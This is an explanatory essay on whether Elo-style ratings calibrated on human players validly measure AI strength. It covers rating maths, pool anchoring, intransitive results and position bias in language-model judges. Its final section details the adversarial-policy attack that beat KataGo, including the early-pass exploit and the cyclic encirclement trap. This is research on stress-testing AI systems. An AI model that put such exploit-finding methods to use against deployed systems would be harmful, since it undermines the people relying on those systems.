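# Are human-calibrated rating scales such as Elo valid for measuring AI strength?

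## What an Elo rating says, and what placing an AI on a human scale assumes

The Elo rating system gives each player a number, and the difference between two players' numbers predicts how they will score against each other. Arpad Elo, a physicist and strong amateur chess player, devised it for the United States Chess Federation, which adopted it in 1960. The International Chess Federation (FIDE) followed in 1970. The system has since spread to other games and sports and to AI research, where chess programs, Go programs and language models that solve programming problems now have Elo ratings. A rating scale is human-calibrated if its numbers get their meaning from human performance. Readers take an AI's rating on such a scale to mean that the AI is as good as people with the same rating. Whether that interpretation is valid depends on how the ratings are produced.

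### From game results to ratings

If one player's rating exceeds another's by d points, that player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. Equal ratings give one half. A lead of 100 points gives 64%, and a lead of 200 gives 76%. At 400 points the exponent becomes −1, so the expected score is 1/1.1, or about 91%, which means odds of 10 to 1. Each further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten.

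The 400 in the Elo formula comes from chess custom. American organisers already treated 200 points as the width of one class of players. The University at Buffalo's *Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data* (2024) explains that, with 400 in the formula, a 200-point lead corresponds to an expected score of close to 75%.

Elo (1978), in *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present*, first assumed that a player's performances are normally distributed around an average, and only later in the book derived the logistic formula above as an alternative. His table compares the two. At a 400-point lead, the normal curve gives the favourite 92.3% and the logistic curve 90.9%, a difference that hardly matters in a tournament. At 600 points, the favourite's odds are 58 to 1 on the normal curve and 31 to 1 on the logistic curve. Elo thought chess players mostly use the part of the curve that covers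 leads of up to 300 points, but the best programs are many hundreds of points above nearly everyone, where the choice of curve makes a real difference.

After each game or event the system corrects the rating:

new rating = old rating + K × (actual score − expected score)

K sets how fast ratings move. FIDE's rating regulations (2023) set it at 40 for newcomers, 20 for most players and 10 for anyone who has reached 2400. With K = 20, a player rated 2000 who meets one rated 1600 gains 1.8 points for a win and loses 18.2 for a defeat. Ten wins and one defeat leave the rating about where it was, because ratings settle at the level where predicted results match actual ones.

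Many modern lists dispense with these step-by-step corrections and fit all the games at once, using the Bradley-Terry model. Ernst Zermelo published it in 1928 in a paper on chess, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, give its usual form. Each player i has a positive strength π_i, and

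probability that i beats j = π_i / (π_i + π_j)

The log-odds of a win equal the difference between the two players' log-strengths. An Elo rating is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of a player's strength π, plus a constant. Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the observed results most probable. The order of the games doesn't affect these fitted strengths, but it does affect ratings from Elo's running update, and *Ranking Unraveled* (Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) counts this among the update's weaknesses for ranking language models.

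Suppose A wins 30 of 40 games against B, and B wins 30 of 40 against C. Odds of 3 to 1 correspond to 191 points, so A is rated 382 points above C. The Elo model multiplies the odds and predicts that A will beat C nine times in ten, although the two have never met. Hamilton and colleagues trace this multiplication rule to the statistician I. J. Good, who showed in 1955 that accepting it leads to the Bradley-Terry model. In terms of ratings, the rule is additivity, meaning that the log-odds of A against C equal those of A against B plus those of B against C. A major reason for having ratings is to predict results between players who have never met, and most comparisons between an AI and a person are such predictions.

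### Anchors and pools

Doubling every player's strength, or adding 100 points to every rating, changes no probability in the model. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) states formally that the fit has a unique solution only up to a scaling of the strengths. Somebody must therefore choose an anchor, a player or group whose fixed rating sets the level for the rest of the list. Elo put strong club players at 2000 because American chess had already done so. He told Badger Chess (1982) that he had kept the old scale "so people would not be confused by changes of numbers", and that his own contribution was to give meaning to the differences. The FIDE regulations still describe the scale as "an arbitrary one".

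FIDE showed how arbitrary rating numbers are in March 2024, when it raised ratings below 2000 because it had decided they had sunk too low. *FIDE adds rating points to more than 300 000 players*, a news report on Chess.com, says that each such player received 40% of the difference between their rating and 2000. A 1500 player rose to 1700 without playing any better, and the gap between players rated 1500 and 1900 shrank from 400 points to 240. Any program that a researcher had described as "1500 level" by FIDE standards now needed a new description.

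A fit also fails when the results do not connect the players. However the players are split into two groups, someone in each group must have beaten someone in the other, a condition Hamilton and colleagues take from a 1957 paper by Lester Ford. Otherwise, some estimated strengths become infinite. A program that wins every game against people therefore gets no finite rating from those games, which show only that it is far above its opponents. For a perfect score, FIDE's conversion table lists a rating difference of 800 points by convention and marks it as notional.

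A rating pool is the set of players whose games with one another determine a rating list. *Giraffe* (2015), a report on a chess program that learned by playing, notes that ratings are comparable only within one pool. Even within a pool, the choice of opponents can affect a player's rating. For years FIDE counted any gap of more than 400 points as 400. A grandmaster who beat someone rated 800 points lower therefore gained 0.8 points at K = 10, while FIDE's table would have awarded nothing for the true gap. *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule* (Friedel, 2025) describes how leading players could "farm" points in this way until October 2025, when FIDE removed the cap for players above 2650.

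### What Elo thought he was measuring

In a 1962 article for the magazine *Chess Life*, excerpted in ChessBase's *Arpad Emre Elo* (2003), Arpad Elo called individual ratings "merely a comparison of performances, no more and no less". He compared rating a player to measuring the position of a cork on rough water with a yardstick that sways on a rope, because the player's form varies and so does the form of the opponents used to measure it.

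Elo was bolder about the system itself. The preface to his book describes it as universal, fit for any activity in which individuals or teams compete in pairs. He also proposed a demanding test, that a rating system is valid if it predicts scores. His system did well by that standard. The July 1972 list put Bobby Fischer 125 rating points above Boris Spassky, which implied that Fischer would score 13.4 points in the 20 games they played for the world championship. He scored 12.5. In a larger check, Elo compared predicted and actual scores for 1,514 entrants in three U.S. Open tournaments. The errors followed the bell curve closely, with 68.7% of them within one standard deviation, compared with 68.2% in theory.

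This is good evidence for the ratings of people who play one another in tournaments. Elo knew that formulas apply less widely than they seem to, and in 1959 he had gone back to first principles because the rating formulas then in use were likely to contain "hidden assumptions which may not conform to reality". His own formula also rests on assumptions, and they matter more when it is used to rate programs instead of people.

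### How an AI gets a number on a human scale

The most direct way to place an AI on a human scale is to have it play people who already have ratings and update its rating as for any new player. Researchers often use Lichess, a free chess site with its own rating pool, for this purpose. But a program on Lichess may play few people. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) reports a rating of 1493 in blitz, or fast chess, for its model, higher than 51% of Lichess players. That rating comes from 55 games, of which 13%, about seven, were against people. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), a study of what the layers of a chess network contribute, also entered programs on Lichess, but they played no people.

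Such ratings belong to a different method, in which an AI plays programs that have played people, or programs whose ratings derive indirectly from such games. Stockfish, a leading chess engine, is a common yardstick because it has 21 adjustable skill levels. According to *Mixture of Masters* (2026), its lowest level corresponds to about 1,320 points, level 5 to about 2,204, and the top level to at least 3,200. A model that scores 50% against the lowest level is therefore rated about 1,320. Those figures come from tournaments in which Stockfish played against itself, and they change with the hardware, the version and the time allowed. The weak levels also lose differently from intermediate amateurs, because they search as deeply as the strong levels and then choose a worse move at random. Stockfish can instead be weakened by limiting its search, but *AI sustains higher strategic tension than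 humans in chess* (2025), which placed people and shallow-searching versions of Stockfish on one estimated scale, calls a strict correlation between search depth and Elo "highly elusive".

Programming contests allow a third procedure, which involves no games. Contestants all work on the same problems, and the organisers rank them by their results. An evaluator can give a language model the problems from a past contest, work out where its score would have placed it in the standings, and calculate the rating a person with those results would have earned. Chatbot leaderboards apply the same arithmetic to people's votes between two models' answers, but they don't rate any human players.

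### The inference and its four assumptions

In testing theory, validity is the degree to which evidence supports the inference people draw from a score. Here, the inference is that a system rated R is stronger than people rated below R. A rating list can be calculated correctly and still provide little support for this inference.

Ranking AI agents against each other requires fewer assumptions than placing them on a human scale. In *Active Evaluation of General Agents*, Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2026) tested methods for ranking agents from a limited number of trials, using simulated data and Atari video games. They found Elo consistently reliable in practice, despite failures that theorists have long known about. But they were testing how well the methods order agents, and that order can be right even if the agents' level relative to people is wrong. Inferring their level relative to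 people rests on four assumptions.

Elo uses one number to predict a player's results against every opponent. An AI's rating is based on games against some players, and applying it to others assumes additivity, meaning that the rating gaps between A and B and between B and C add up to the gap between A and C. Hamilton and colleagues give a testable form of this condition: for any three players, the cycle "A beats B, B beats C, C beats A" must be exactly as probable as its reverse. Real play can violate this condition, sometimes badly. For example, KataGo, a Go program far above every human on rating lists, loses to a program that beginners can beat.

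The human and AI pools must also be linked, meaning that shared players or games put them on one scale. If the link is off by 200 points, a person and a program with equal ratings will split the points about 76 to 24 instead of evenly. Predictions within each pool would be unaffected, so more games within either pool would not reveal the error. There is evidence of such errors on Lichess, where *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) describes people and bots as two "somewhat miscalibrated" pools. Its largest model earned a significantly higher rating from 174 games against people than from 228 games against opponents who were nearly all bots. *Giraffe* (2015) had found too few games between computers and FIDE-rated players to establish an accurate relationship between those two pools.

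People and AI must earn their ratings under comparable conditions. FIDE rates a game involving a player with 2400 points or more only if each player has at least two hours of thinking time, assuming a game of 60 moves. Blitz games on Lichess start with three or five minutes per player. This difference may matter less among people than one would expect, since Elo found that results in very fast chess correlate well with results in slow chess. But programs and people may not gain equally from an extra hour, and a better computer can change a program's strength overnight. A program's rating therefore applies strictly to that program on given hardware with a given amount of time.

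Finally, the opponents met so far must represent the opponents that matter. A player's tournament total, Elo wrote, "reflects only his performance against the particular competition he encounters". Playing more games reduces the effect of chance. By Elo's table, the standard deviation of a rating falls from 52 points after 30 games to 28 after 100. But extra games help much less if they repeat earlier games or involve the same few opponents. The bots in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* kept meeting the few weak programs available, and because they played without any randomness after the opening, many of their games repeated earlier ones. Daynauth and colleagues examined a confidence interval of only about two points either way on Chatbot Arena, a large chatbot leaderboard, and noted that such a narrow interval does not guarantee how a model will do against opponents it has yet to meet.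 Which opponents matter depends on what the rating is for. A sample of club players is enough for someone who wants a sparring partner for club players, but a claim that a system is stronger than people also covers the person who has studied it and is looking for its weaknesses.

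## When one number cannot describe who beats whom

Rock, paper and scissors have no strongest member, so no three ratings could show which beats which. Results between players are sometimes cyclic in the same way, wholly or in part. A set of players is transitive if A usually beats C whenever A usually beats B and B usually beats C. Elo needs a stronger property called additivity, which means that the log-odds of A beating C equal the log-odds of A beating B plus the log-odds of B beating C. A rating list can therefore be misleading because results contain cycles, or because they lack additivity even without cycles.

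### Two examples

Suppose three players meet equally often. A beats B 75% of the time, B beats C 75% of the time, and C beats A 75% of the time. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) proves that the best-fitting Elo ratings are those for which each player's predicted total score equals the actual total. Here every player averages 0.75 points against one opponent and 0.25 against the other, for a total of 1. Equal ratings also predict a total of 1 for each player, so they are the best fit, and more games at the same win rates would not change them. The Elo formula then predicts 50% for every game, although every pairing has a clear favourite.

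In the second example, A beats B and B beats C, each 75% of the time. As in the earlier chain, this gives A a 382-point lead over C and a predicted score of 90%. Suppose A's true score against C is 76%. The players are transitive, since A beats both of the others and B beats C, and A does slightly better against C than B does. But a 76% score corresponds to a lead of only 200 points, so the list overstates A's lead over C by 182 points.

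If A and C now start playing each other, the ratings shift to a compromise between the results of the three pairs. Once all three pairs have played equally often, the best fit puts A 135 points above B, and B 135 points above C. It predicts 68.5% for A against B and for B against C, where the true figure is 75%, and 82.5% for A against C, where the true figure is 76%. The order is right, but all three predictions are wrong by about 6.5 percentage points. Even though nobody's play differs, A's lead over C is 382 points if they never meet, 270 if they meet as often as the other pairs, and approaches 200 if most of the games are between them.

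A new program that has played only established programs is in the same position as A in this example. If additivity fails, its predicted score against people can be too high, as A's is here, or too low.

### Adding copies of a player

Ratings also depend on who else is in the pool. In the earlier circle, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 75% of the time. If a second player who plays exactly like C joins, B has two opponents it usually beats, and A has two it usually loses to. The two copies of C score 50% against each other, and every pair still meets equally often. With C set at 0, the best-fitting ratings change as follows.

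| Copies of C | Rating of A | Rating of B | Elo's prediction for B against A | True score of B against A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 25% |
| 2 | −44 | +44 | 62% | 25% |
| 10 | −140 | +140 | 83% | 25% |
| Very many | −191 | +191 | 90% | 25% |

With ten copies of C in the pool, B leads A by about 280 points but still loses three out of four games to A. Balduzzi and colleagues give a similar example with players who win 99% of their games, where one extra copy of C makes B look better than everyone else.

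Copies are a realistic problem in AI evaluation because developers often enter several versions of one program. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that evaluators cannot easily tell whether two neural networks that look different have different skills. Copies distort the ratings only when results have a cyclic part. If the results were additive, each extra game would support the same ratings.

### Separating ratings from cycles

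To measure that part, Balduzzi and colleagues propose first converting each pair's win rate into log-odds. They then average each player's log-odds against the whole field, counting the player against itself as zero. The differences between these averages are the transitive component, which is additive by construction and so contains everything that a single rating per player can express. The remainder is the cyclic component.

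In the circle of three, every average is zero and the whole pattern is cyclic. In the second example, A leads B by 191 Elo points, B leads C by 191, and A leads C by 200. The averages are +130, 0 and −130, which account for leads of 130, 130 and about 260. The remainder is roughly 60 points each for A over B, B over C, and C over A, so even these transitive results contain a small rock-paper-scissors pattern. The Elo formula can reproduce all the win rates exactly only if this remainder is zero.

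The cyclic component can be large because there are far more pairs than players. For m players, there are m(m − 1)/2 pairs, each adding one dimension, and *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) assigns (m − 1)(m − 2)/2 of those dimensions to the cyclic part. With 20 players, the cyclic part has 171 of the 190 dimensions, which leaves 19 for the ratings. Whether real results fill the cyclic dimensions is an empirical question.

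Some Go programs beat each other in a cycle. Balduzzi and colleagues fitted Elo ratings to published results for seven variants of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and for an older program called Zen. One variant relied on a value network, which estimates who is winning, and another on a policy network, which proposes moves. The value variant beat the policy variant in 70% of games, the policy variant beat Zen in nearly all of their games, and Zen beat the value variant in 60%. The Elo ratings implied that the policy variant would beat the value variant 59% of the time and that the value variant would beat Zen 58% of the time, so the favourite was wrong in two of the three pairings. A rating method that gives each player extra numbers to represent cycles gave the right favourite in all three.

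Elo can also put players in the wrong order when there are no cycles. *On the Limitations of Elo* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) describes a transitive game with three players in which the first narrowly beats both others and the second beats the third by a wide margin. If the first player wins 55% of its games against each opponent and the second wins 95% against the third, then from one game against each opponent the first expects 1.10 points and the second expects 1.40. The best-fitting Elo ratings put the second player about 77 points above the first and predict that it will score 61% against the first, although it actually wins only 45% of those games. A player can thus earn a high rating by reliably beating weak opponents, even if it loses more often than it wins against the best player in the pool.

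A stricter kind of transitivity excludes this case. It requires the better player to score at least as well as the worse one against every third player. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) prove in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* that Elo then recovers the true order, given enough games, if all pairings are equally likely. They also show that under uneven matchmaking it can still get the order wrong, however many games are played. Matchmaking is uneven in most of the pools where AI systems earn ratings, because ladders pair players of similar rating and researchers choose test opponents for convenience.

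### The spinning top

Cycles would matter less for judging strong AI systems if they occurred mainly among mediocre players. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) propose that the games people enjoy have this structure. They picture a game as a spinning top, where height represents strength and the width at each height represents the amount of cycling among strategies of that strength. The top is narrow at the bottom because few strategies lose to everything. It is wide in the middle, where many styles work well against some opponents and badly against others, and narrows again towards perfect play. Their argument starts from the premise that a game must reward practice and leave room for different styles to keep people interested.

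In the paper, Czarnecki and colleagues prove that very long cycles exist. Their proof uses a large set of Go strategies, each with its own identification number. In the opening, each player places stones on its own half of the board in an order that encodes its strategy's number. Both players then look up the winner in a table agreed in advance and play to produce that result. The table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, including a cycle through all the strategies. The researchers calculate that the players can exchange at least 1,000 bits before the result is settled, so Go has a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. Even in noughts and crosses, 47 strategies can be arranged in any pattern of wins and losses.

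No sensible player would use such strategies, as the paper acknowledges. They are weak because they use the opening to send signals and sometimes lose on purpose. The proof shows that enormous numbers of cycles are possible, but not how often they arise between players who are trying to win.

The team sampled about 1,000 computer players for each game. Most were search programs set to different depths, with different random seeds to vary their play, and some tried to lose. The nine games that people really play included Connect Four, noughts and crosses, and Go on a 3×3 board. For StarCraft II, a strategy video game, the players came from the training of DeepMind's AlphaStar. To measure cycling, the team found the mixture of strategies that no single strategy beats on average. The strategies in that mixture form the first cluster. The team then removed them and repeated the calculation to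 get a second cluster, and so on down to the weakest players. A large cluster means that many strategies are needed to cover one another's weaknesses at that level.

In all nine games, the clusters were largest at middling strength and shrank in both directions. In Blotto, a game from the theory literature in which two players divide troops between battlefields, the clusters instead kept growing with strength, because good play consists of mixing more and more arrangements of troops. The mathematics of games therefore doesn't guarantee that clusters shrink at high strength, and even in 3×3 Go the strongest group still needed some variety of style.

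The experiment is good evidence about players sampled across a range of general strength, but weaker evidence about the strongest AI systems, because the sampling procedure did not look for players that are bad in general and good against one strong opponent. Such players can exist without appearing among 1,000 search programs. In full-sized Go, for example, one program beats KataGo but loses to beginners. Czarnecki and colleagues warn that training can produce weak strategies that beat the opponents they were trained against and little else, and argue that cycles may therefore cause more problems for algorithms than for people.

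### Cycles in human chess

People may play differently from search programs, so Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, looked for the spinning top in human games. They drew on more than one billion records from Lichess and the Free Internet Chess Server, sampling 120,000 Lichess games for each month from 2013 onwards. They measured cluster sizes, as Czarnecki and colleagues had, and counted rock-paper-scissors cycles of length three. Both measures peaked at ratings between 1300 and 1700 in every year and on both sites. *JiangJun* (2023), a study of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess, found the same shape in human games, with fewer cycles above and below the middle ratings.

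Sanjaya and colleagues suggest that these cycles help explain why many club players get stuck in that range, since players there have to learn to meet many different styles. But the range is also where most players are, and the method makes this overlap hard to interpret. The "players" in the calculation are narrow bands of ratings, and a cycle means that one band outscored a second, which outscored a third, which outscored the first. Each band averages over many people, which may hide cycles between individual styles. Neighbouring bands are also so evenly matched that chance alone can reverse a result.

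When no game existed between two bands, Sanjaya and colleagues filled the gap with the score that Elo predicts, and Elo's predictions cannot contain cycles. These filled-in scores should be most common at the extremes, where players are few, so the method removes some cycles from the same regions where the spinning top hypothesis expects few. The measurements agree with the hypothesis, but they test it less strongly than a billion games would suggest.

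Bertrand and colleagues analysed individual players, looking at the main pattern in win rates across 4.7 million Lichess games between players rated above 2400 and players rated above 2200. For pairs who had met more than 80 times, that pattern was fully transitive. Professional StarCraft results looked less transitive than chess, even for pairs with more than 200 games. Strong human chess players thus come close to a single order of strength. However, they learned from similar games and books, and none of them spent months preparing for one opponent's blind spots, as an adversarial program can.

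### Circular judgments by language models

Evaluators of language models often replace the game with a comparison of two written answers, judged by another language model. AlpacaEval, a widely used test of this kind, gives each model the same instructions as a fixed baseline model and ranks it by how often the judge prefers its answers to the baseline's. This method assumes that a different baseline would produce the same ranking. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*.

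They first chose groups of three models and counted the instructions on which the judge's preferences were circular. With OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo as judge, the share was between 4% and 8.5%, and highest when the three models were of similar quality. With the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, it was between 21% and 23% whichever models were compared. Much of the circularity came from position bias, a tendency to prefer an answer because it appears first or second. GPT-3.5-Turbo showed this bias in at least one comparison for more than 96% of instructions. But GPT-4-Turbo also gave circular judgments on instructions where swapping the order of the answers did not change its preferences, so position bias is only part of the cause.

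When Xu and colleagues averaged over all the instructions, the circles disappeared. Among 20 models, there were no three in which the first beat the second, the second beat the third and the third beat the first. But the rating gaps still did not add up. GPT-4-Turbo, which was also one of the contestants, scored 50% against GPT-4o, and GPT-4o scored 68% against Claude 3 Opus. GPT-4-Turbo should therefore have scored 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but it scored 72%, about 33 Elo points more. Small departures like this one were enough to reorder the list. When they used each of the 20 models in turn as the baseline, only 20% of the models kept the same rank throughout. On average, 61% kept the same rank between any two baselines.

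Changing the instructions to the judge helped little. A checklist of criteria made circular preferences slightly rarer. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced position bias but made circular preferences more common. *ELSPR* (2025), a later study of the same problem, also reports limited gains from new prompts. Xu and colleagues had more success with a tournament in which every model met every other, followed by a Bradley-Terry fit. With both methods corrected for answer length, the tournament raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people do the judging, from 95.0% to 96.4%.

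That remedy removes the dependence on one baseline, but it averages over the non-additive part of the results without describing it. The fitted ratings still depend on which models take part, just as the ratings in the circle depended on the number of copies of C. Xu and colleagues tested only two judges, both now old, and the better judge's preferences were much less circular than the weaker one's, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about current judges. The finding about baselines applies more widely, because it requires only closely ranked models and slightly non-additive results.

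### How well Elo predicts human results

Despite these failures, Elo predicts the results of ordinary players rather well. But Tang, Wang and Jin rejected the Bradley-Terry model, which underlies Elo, on all eight sets of real results they examined: chess, Go, tennis, Scrabble, StarCraft, the board game renju, deck types in the card game Hearthstone, and language models on Chatbot Arena. For most of these, they estimated ratings from half the games, then checked whether adding those ratings as separate predictors improved a Bradley-Terry fit to the other half. If the model were true, the added ratings would contribute only noise, but they improved the fit. For the language models, they used a variant of this test.

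They then compared how well different systems predicted each next result. Elo and two related systems, Glicko and TrueSkill, rank players by one number, though the latter two also track how uncertain that number is. The more flexible systems gave each player several numbers or estimated every pair's win rate separately. On seven of the eight datasets, the best predictor was Elo, Glicko or TrueSkill. The exception was Hearthstone, where deck types counter one another. Elo itself was not the best on all seven, and in chess and Go a model with several numbers per player predicted slightly better than Elo did.

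Tang and colleagues explain this by splitting a system's prediction error into two parts. The first comes from wrong assumptions about how results arise, and a flexible model reduces it. The second comes from not yet having learned the model's parameters, and it grows with the number of parameters. Human players usually have few games compared with the number of possible opponents. In the chess data, 185,000 players averaged about 125 games each, so almost no pair had met. With so little data, a slightly wrong model that learns quickly predicts better than a more realistic model that learns slowly. In simulations with many games per player, the flexible systems overtook Elo when the results were not additive.

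This defence applies only partly to AI. Programs can play one another thousands of times, which gives evaluators enough data to detect patterns that Elo misses. On Chatbot Arena, 129 models averaged about 23,000 comparisons each, yet all the rating systems predicted almost equally well, so plentiful data does not by itself make cycles important. A more serious problem is that these prediction scores average over the games that took place, and most ladder games are between players of similar rating. A rating system can predict well on average and still fail on rare pairings, including those with the wide rating gaps people have in mind when they call a program superhuman.

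In human chess, the formula clearly overestimates the favourite's score when the rating gap is wide. Sonas (2024), a statistician who advises FIDE, examines five years of FIDE-rated games at standard time limits in *Sonas Final Report as of 11 JAN 2024*. Players with a 200-point advantage scored 68%, while the formula predicts 76%. At K = 20, the favourite loses an average of 15 to 20 rating points over ten such games. ChessBase's *What's Wrong With the Elo System?* covers 22,150 games from 2017 to 2019 between players rated in the 1900s and players rated in the 1400s. The favourites scored 86.6%, while FIDE's tables predicted 92%, the most the 400-point rule allows. Without that rule, the formula predicts about 95% for a 500-point gap.

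For top players, the same rule caused the opposite error. Friedel recounts that the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura gained nine points in 2025 from 11 wins against players rated as low as 1800.

The shortfalls among ordinary players do not seem to be caused by cycles. Favourites rated 200 points ahead scored 68%, which corresponds to a real lead of 131 points, and those rated about 500 points ahead scored 86.6%, which corresponds to 324. In both cases, the real lead is roughly 65% of the listed one. Ratings that were spread too widely would produce a constant proportion like this, and random errors in individual ratings would also make favourites fall short. Ken Regan, a computer scientist who studies chess ratings, says in Krunic's *Interview with Ken Regan* (2024) that rating formulas have generally worked remarkably well, but that FIDE's ratings below 2000 had gone wrong. Organisers can fix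 a stretched scale, but not a cycle, with one correction for everybody. FIDE made such a correction in March 2024.

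## The Go program that beats KataGo and loses to beginners

Rating gaps in human chess are too wide by a roughly constant proportion, so organisers can correct them by rescaling. No rescaling could fix a result from Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) describe a program that won 97% of its games against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, but lost to people who had barely learned the game. They call such a program an adversarial policy, meaning a player trained to beat one particular opponent, the victim, rather than to play well in general.

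### Go and KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a grid, usually 19 lines by 19. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures an opponent's group by filling its last liberty. A group is dead if its owner can no longer save it. Players usually leave dead groups on the board, since capturing them wastes moves. The game ends when both players pass, and whoever controls more of the board wins. Amateur ranks rise from about 30 kyu, for beginners, to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan upwards.

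KataGo, which David Wu published in 2019, combines a neural network with a search. For any position, the network gives a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of who will win. The search uses both to explore how the game might continue. The number of positions it examines before each move is called its number of visits. KataGo learned by playing against copies of itself, and the version that Wang and colleagues attacked had learned from about 57 million such games. Through a chain of comparisons with other programs, they estimate that this version plays like a weak professional when it doesn't search, and better than any human when it uses more than about 128 visits.

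### Training against a frozen opponent

Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, on games against a frozen copy of KataGo. In self-play, the opponent would have improved along with it. The researchers could give KataGo's network any position and read its output, but they did not use its weights, the internal numbers set by training. Anyone who can run a copy of a Go program has this much access. During a game, the adversary could only place stones or pass.

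The adversary had its own search and its own network, which was much smaller than KataGo's and started with random weights. A self-play program searches as if its opponent chooses moves the same way it does. That would have been badly wrong here, so whenever the adversary's search reached a position where it was KataGo's turn, it took a move from KataGo's network. The adversary trained only on its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo, not imitate it.

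A player with random weights loses nearly every game to a strong program, which gives it little to learn from. The researchers therefore first trained the adversary against weak versions saved early in KataGo's training, and moved to a stronger one each time the adversary won more than half its games. Once the adversary could beat the final network, they gradually increased KataGo's search to as many as 131,072 visits per move, while the adversary used 600.

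Wang and colleagues were looking for a failure of transitivity, in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats a third player, and that player beats the adversary. If this procedure had simply produced a better Go player than KataGo, the result would not have cast doubt on ratings.

### The first attack: an early pass

Training the first adversary took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo without search. It secured one corner, let KataGo spread over the rest of the board, and left a few stones scattered in KataGo's area. KataGo then passed, the adversary passed too, and the game ended. Under the computer rules in use, an empty area counts for a player only if no enemy stone borders it, so the scattered stones cancelled much of KataGo's territory.

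KataGo passed and lost in 247 of 250 sampled games. After its last move, it predicted a win by about 134 points on average, when it was one move away from losing by 86.

Two people finishing such a game would agree that the scattered stones were dead, remove them and award KataGo the win. Some critics suspected that KataGo had passed because it was following human customs. Wang and colleagues replied that they had switched off its optional features for human-style play, and that it had trained on these rules at least as much as on any others. The blunder was therefore real, but it depended on a scoring convention that people don't use, and searching with as few as 32 visits prevented it.

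The researchers then patched KataGo so that it could pass only when all its other legal moves were inside territory it could not lose. The patched version was nearly as strong as the original, winning 461 of 1,000 games against it when both used 2,048 visits. It also won all 1,000 games against the first adversary. Wang and colleagues trained a new adversary against the patched version.

### The second attack: a ring of stones

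The new adversary won with what its makers call the cyclic attack. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, describes it as a double encirclement. The adversary builds a small group, KataGo surrounds it, and the adversary then surrounds KataGo's encircling stones. Those stones form a closed ring with enemy stones inside and outside. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it.

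Wang and colleagues describe a typical game in which KataGo played black at 1,600 visits. The adversary's first moves were poor, and before move 10 KataGo's estimated chance of winning was above 90%. At move 20 the adversary began building a small group, dead by normal standards, in one quarter of the board. Elsewhere it played close to the edges and left the centre to KataGo. From move 74 it used the small group as the inner part of a trap, and over more than 100 moves it closed in from outside on the ring of KataGo's stones around that group. Until move 189 KataGo could have saved the ring with a straightforward move that even a person with a few months' experience might have found. After that the ring could not escape, though the game went on for another 109 moves.

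KataGo's estimates show the same error. For most of the game, it typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99%, and the estimate often fell sharply only one move before the capture.

| KataGo version and visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Patched, no search | 1,048 | 100% |
| Patched, 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Original, 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Original, 1 million | 50 | 82% |
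| Original, 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The last two results are less precise than the others. A 72% win rate over 50 games is compatible with a true rate between about 58% and 83%. But the adversary still won most of the games with 600 visits against KataGo's ten million, which can take more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer.

More search does help KataGo. The researchers tested it on ten positions where, at 1,600 visits, it had made its losing mistake against an earlier version of the adversary. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. But the final adversary had trained against deeper search, and its traps took longer to play out. The researchers chose five positions from games this adversary had won against KataGo at a million visits. KataGo could still have saved all five, but even with a billion visits it chose a losing move in each.

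Training this adversary took 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and a version saved at 7.6% already won 94% of its games against patched KataGo at 4,096 visits. Discovering the weakness this way therefore takes considerable resources, but using it afterwards takes few.

### Other programs and a human imitator

The adversary occasionally beats programs it never trained against, which suggests that it did not just memorise quirks of a single network. Wang and colleagues tested it without further training on Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, two other programs stronger than any human. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%), even though its search still predicted their moves as if they were KataGo. A player of its general level should have won none. In the comments on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong,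 the team calculated that a person who scored 3.5% against the world's top human would rank among the best 250 players.

The human replication is stronger evidence of a shared weakness. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. On the online Go server KGS, he won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot set up by someone outside the team, which was the strongest bot available there at the time. He also gave the bot head starts of three, five and nine stones, and won each time. According to Wang and colleagues, a human professional with a nine-stone head start would win virtually every game against any opponent. Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits.

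Pelrine's wins show that the attack doesn't depend on reading KataGo's network during play, or on a precise pattern of stones that only a machine could produce. Other players have since used the attack against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. But Pelrine is an expert, while the adversary plays like a beginner, so these games don't show that a human beginner could win the same way.

To see how well the adversary plays Go in general, a novice on the team played it and won, by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. The team then put it on KGS for a month, where it played more than 2,300 games against the public and received a rank of about 17 kyu, a novice's level. One flaw is that the adversary's search predicted people's moves as if they were KataGo's. A better model of people might have helped somewhat, but Wang and colleagues doubt that the adversary would have won many more games, since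 their adversaries transferred poorly even to other versions of KataGo.

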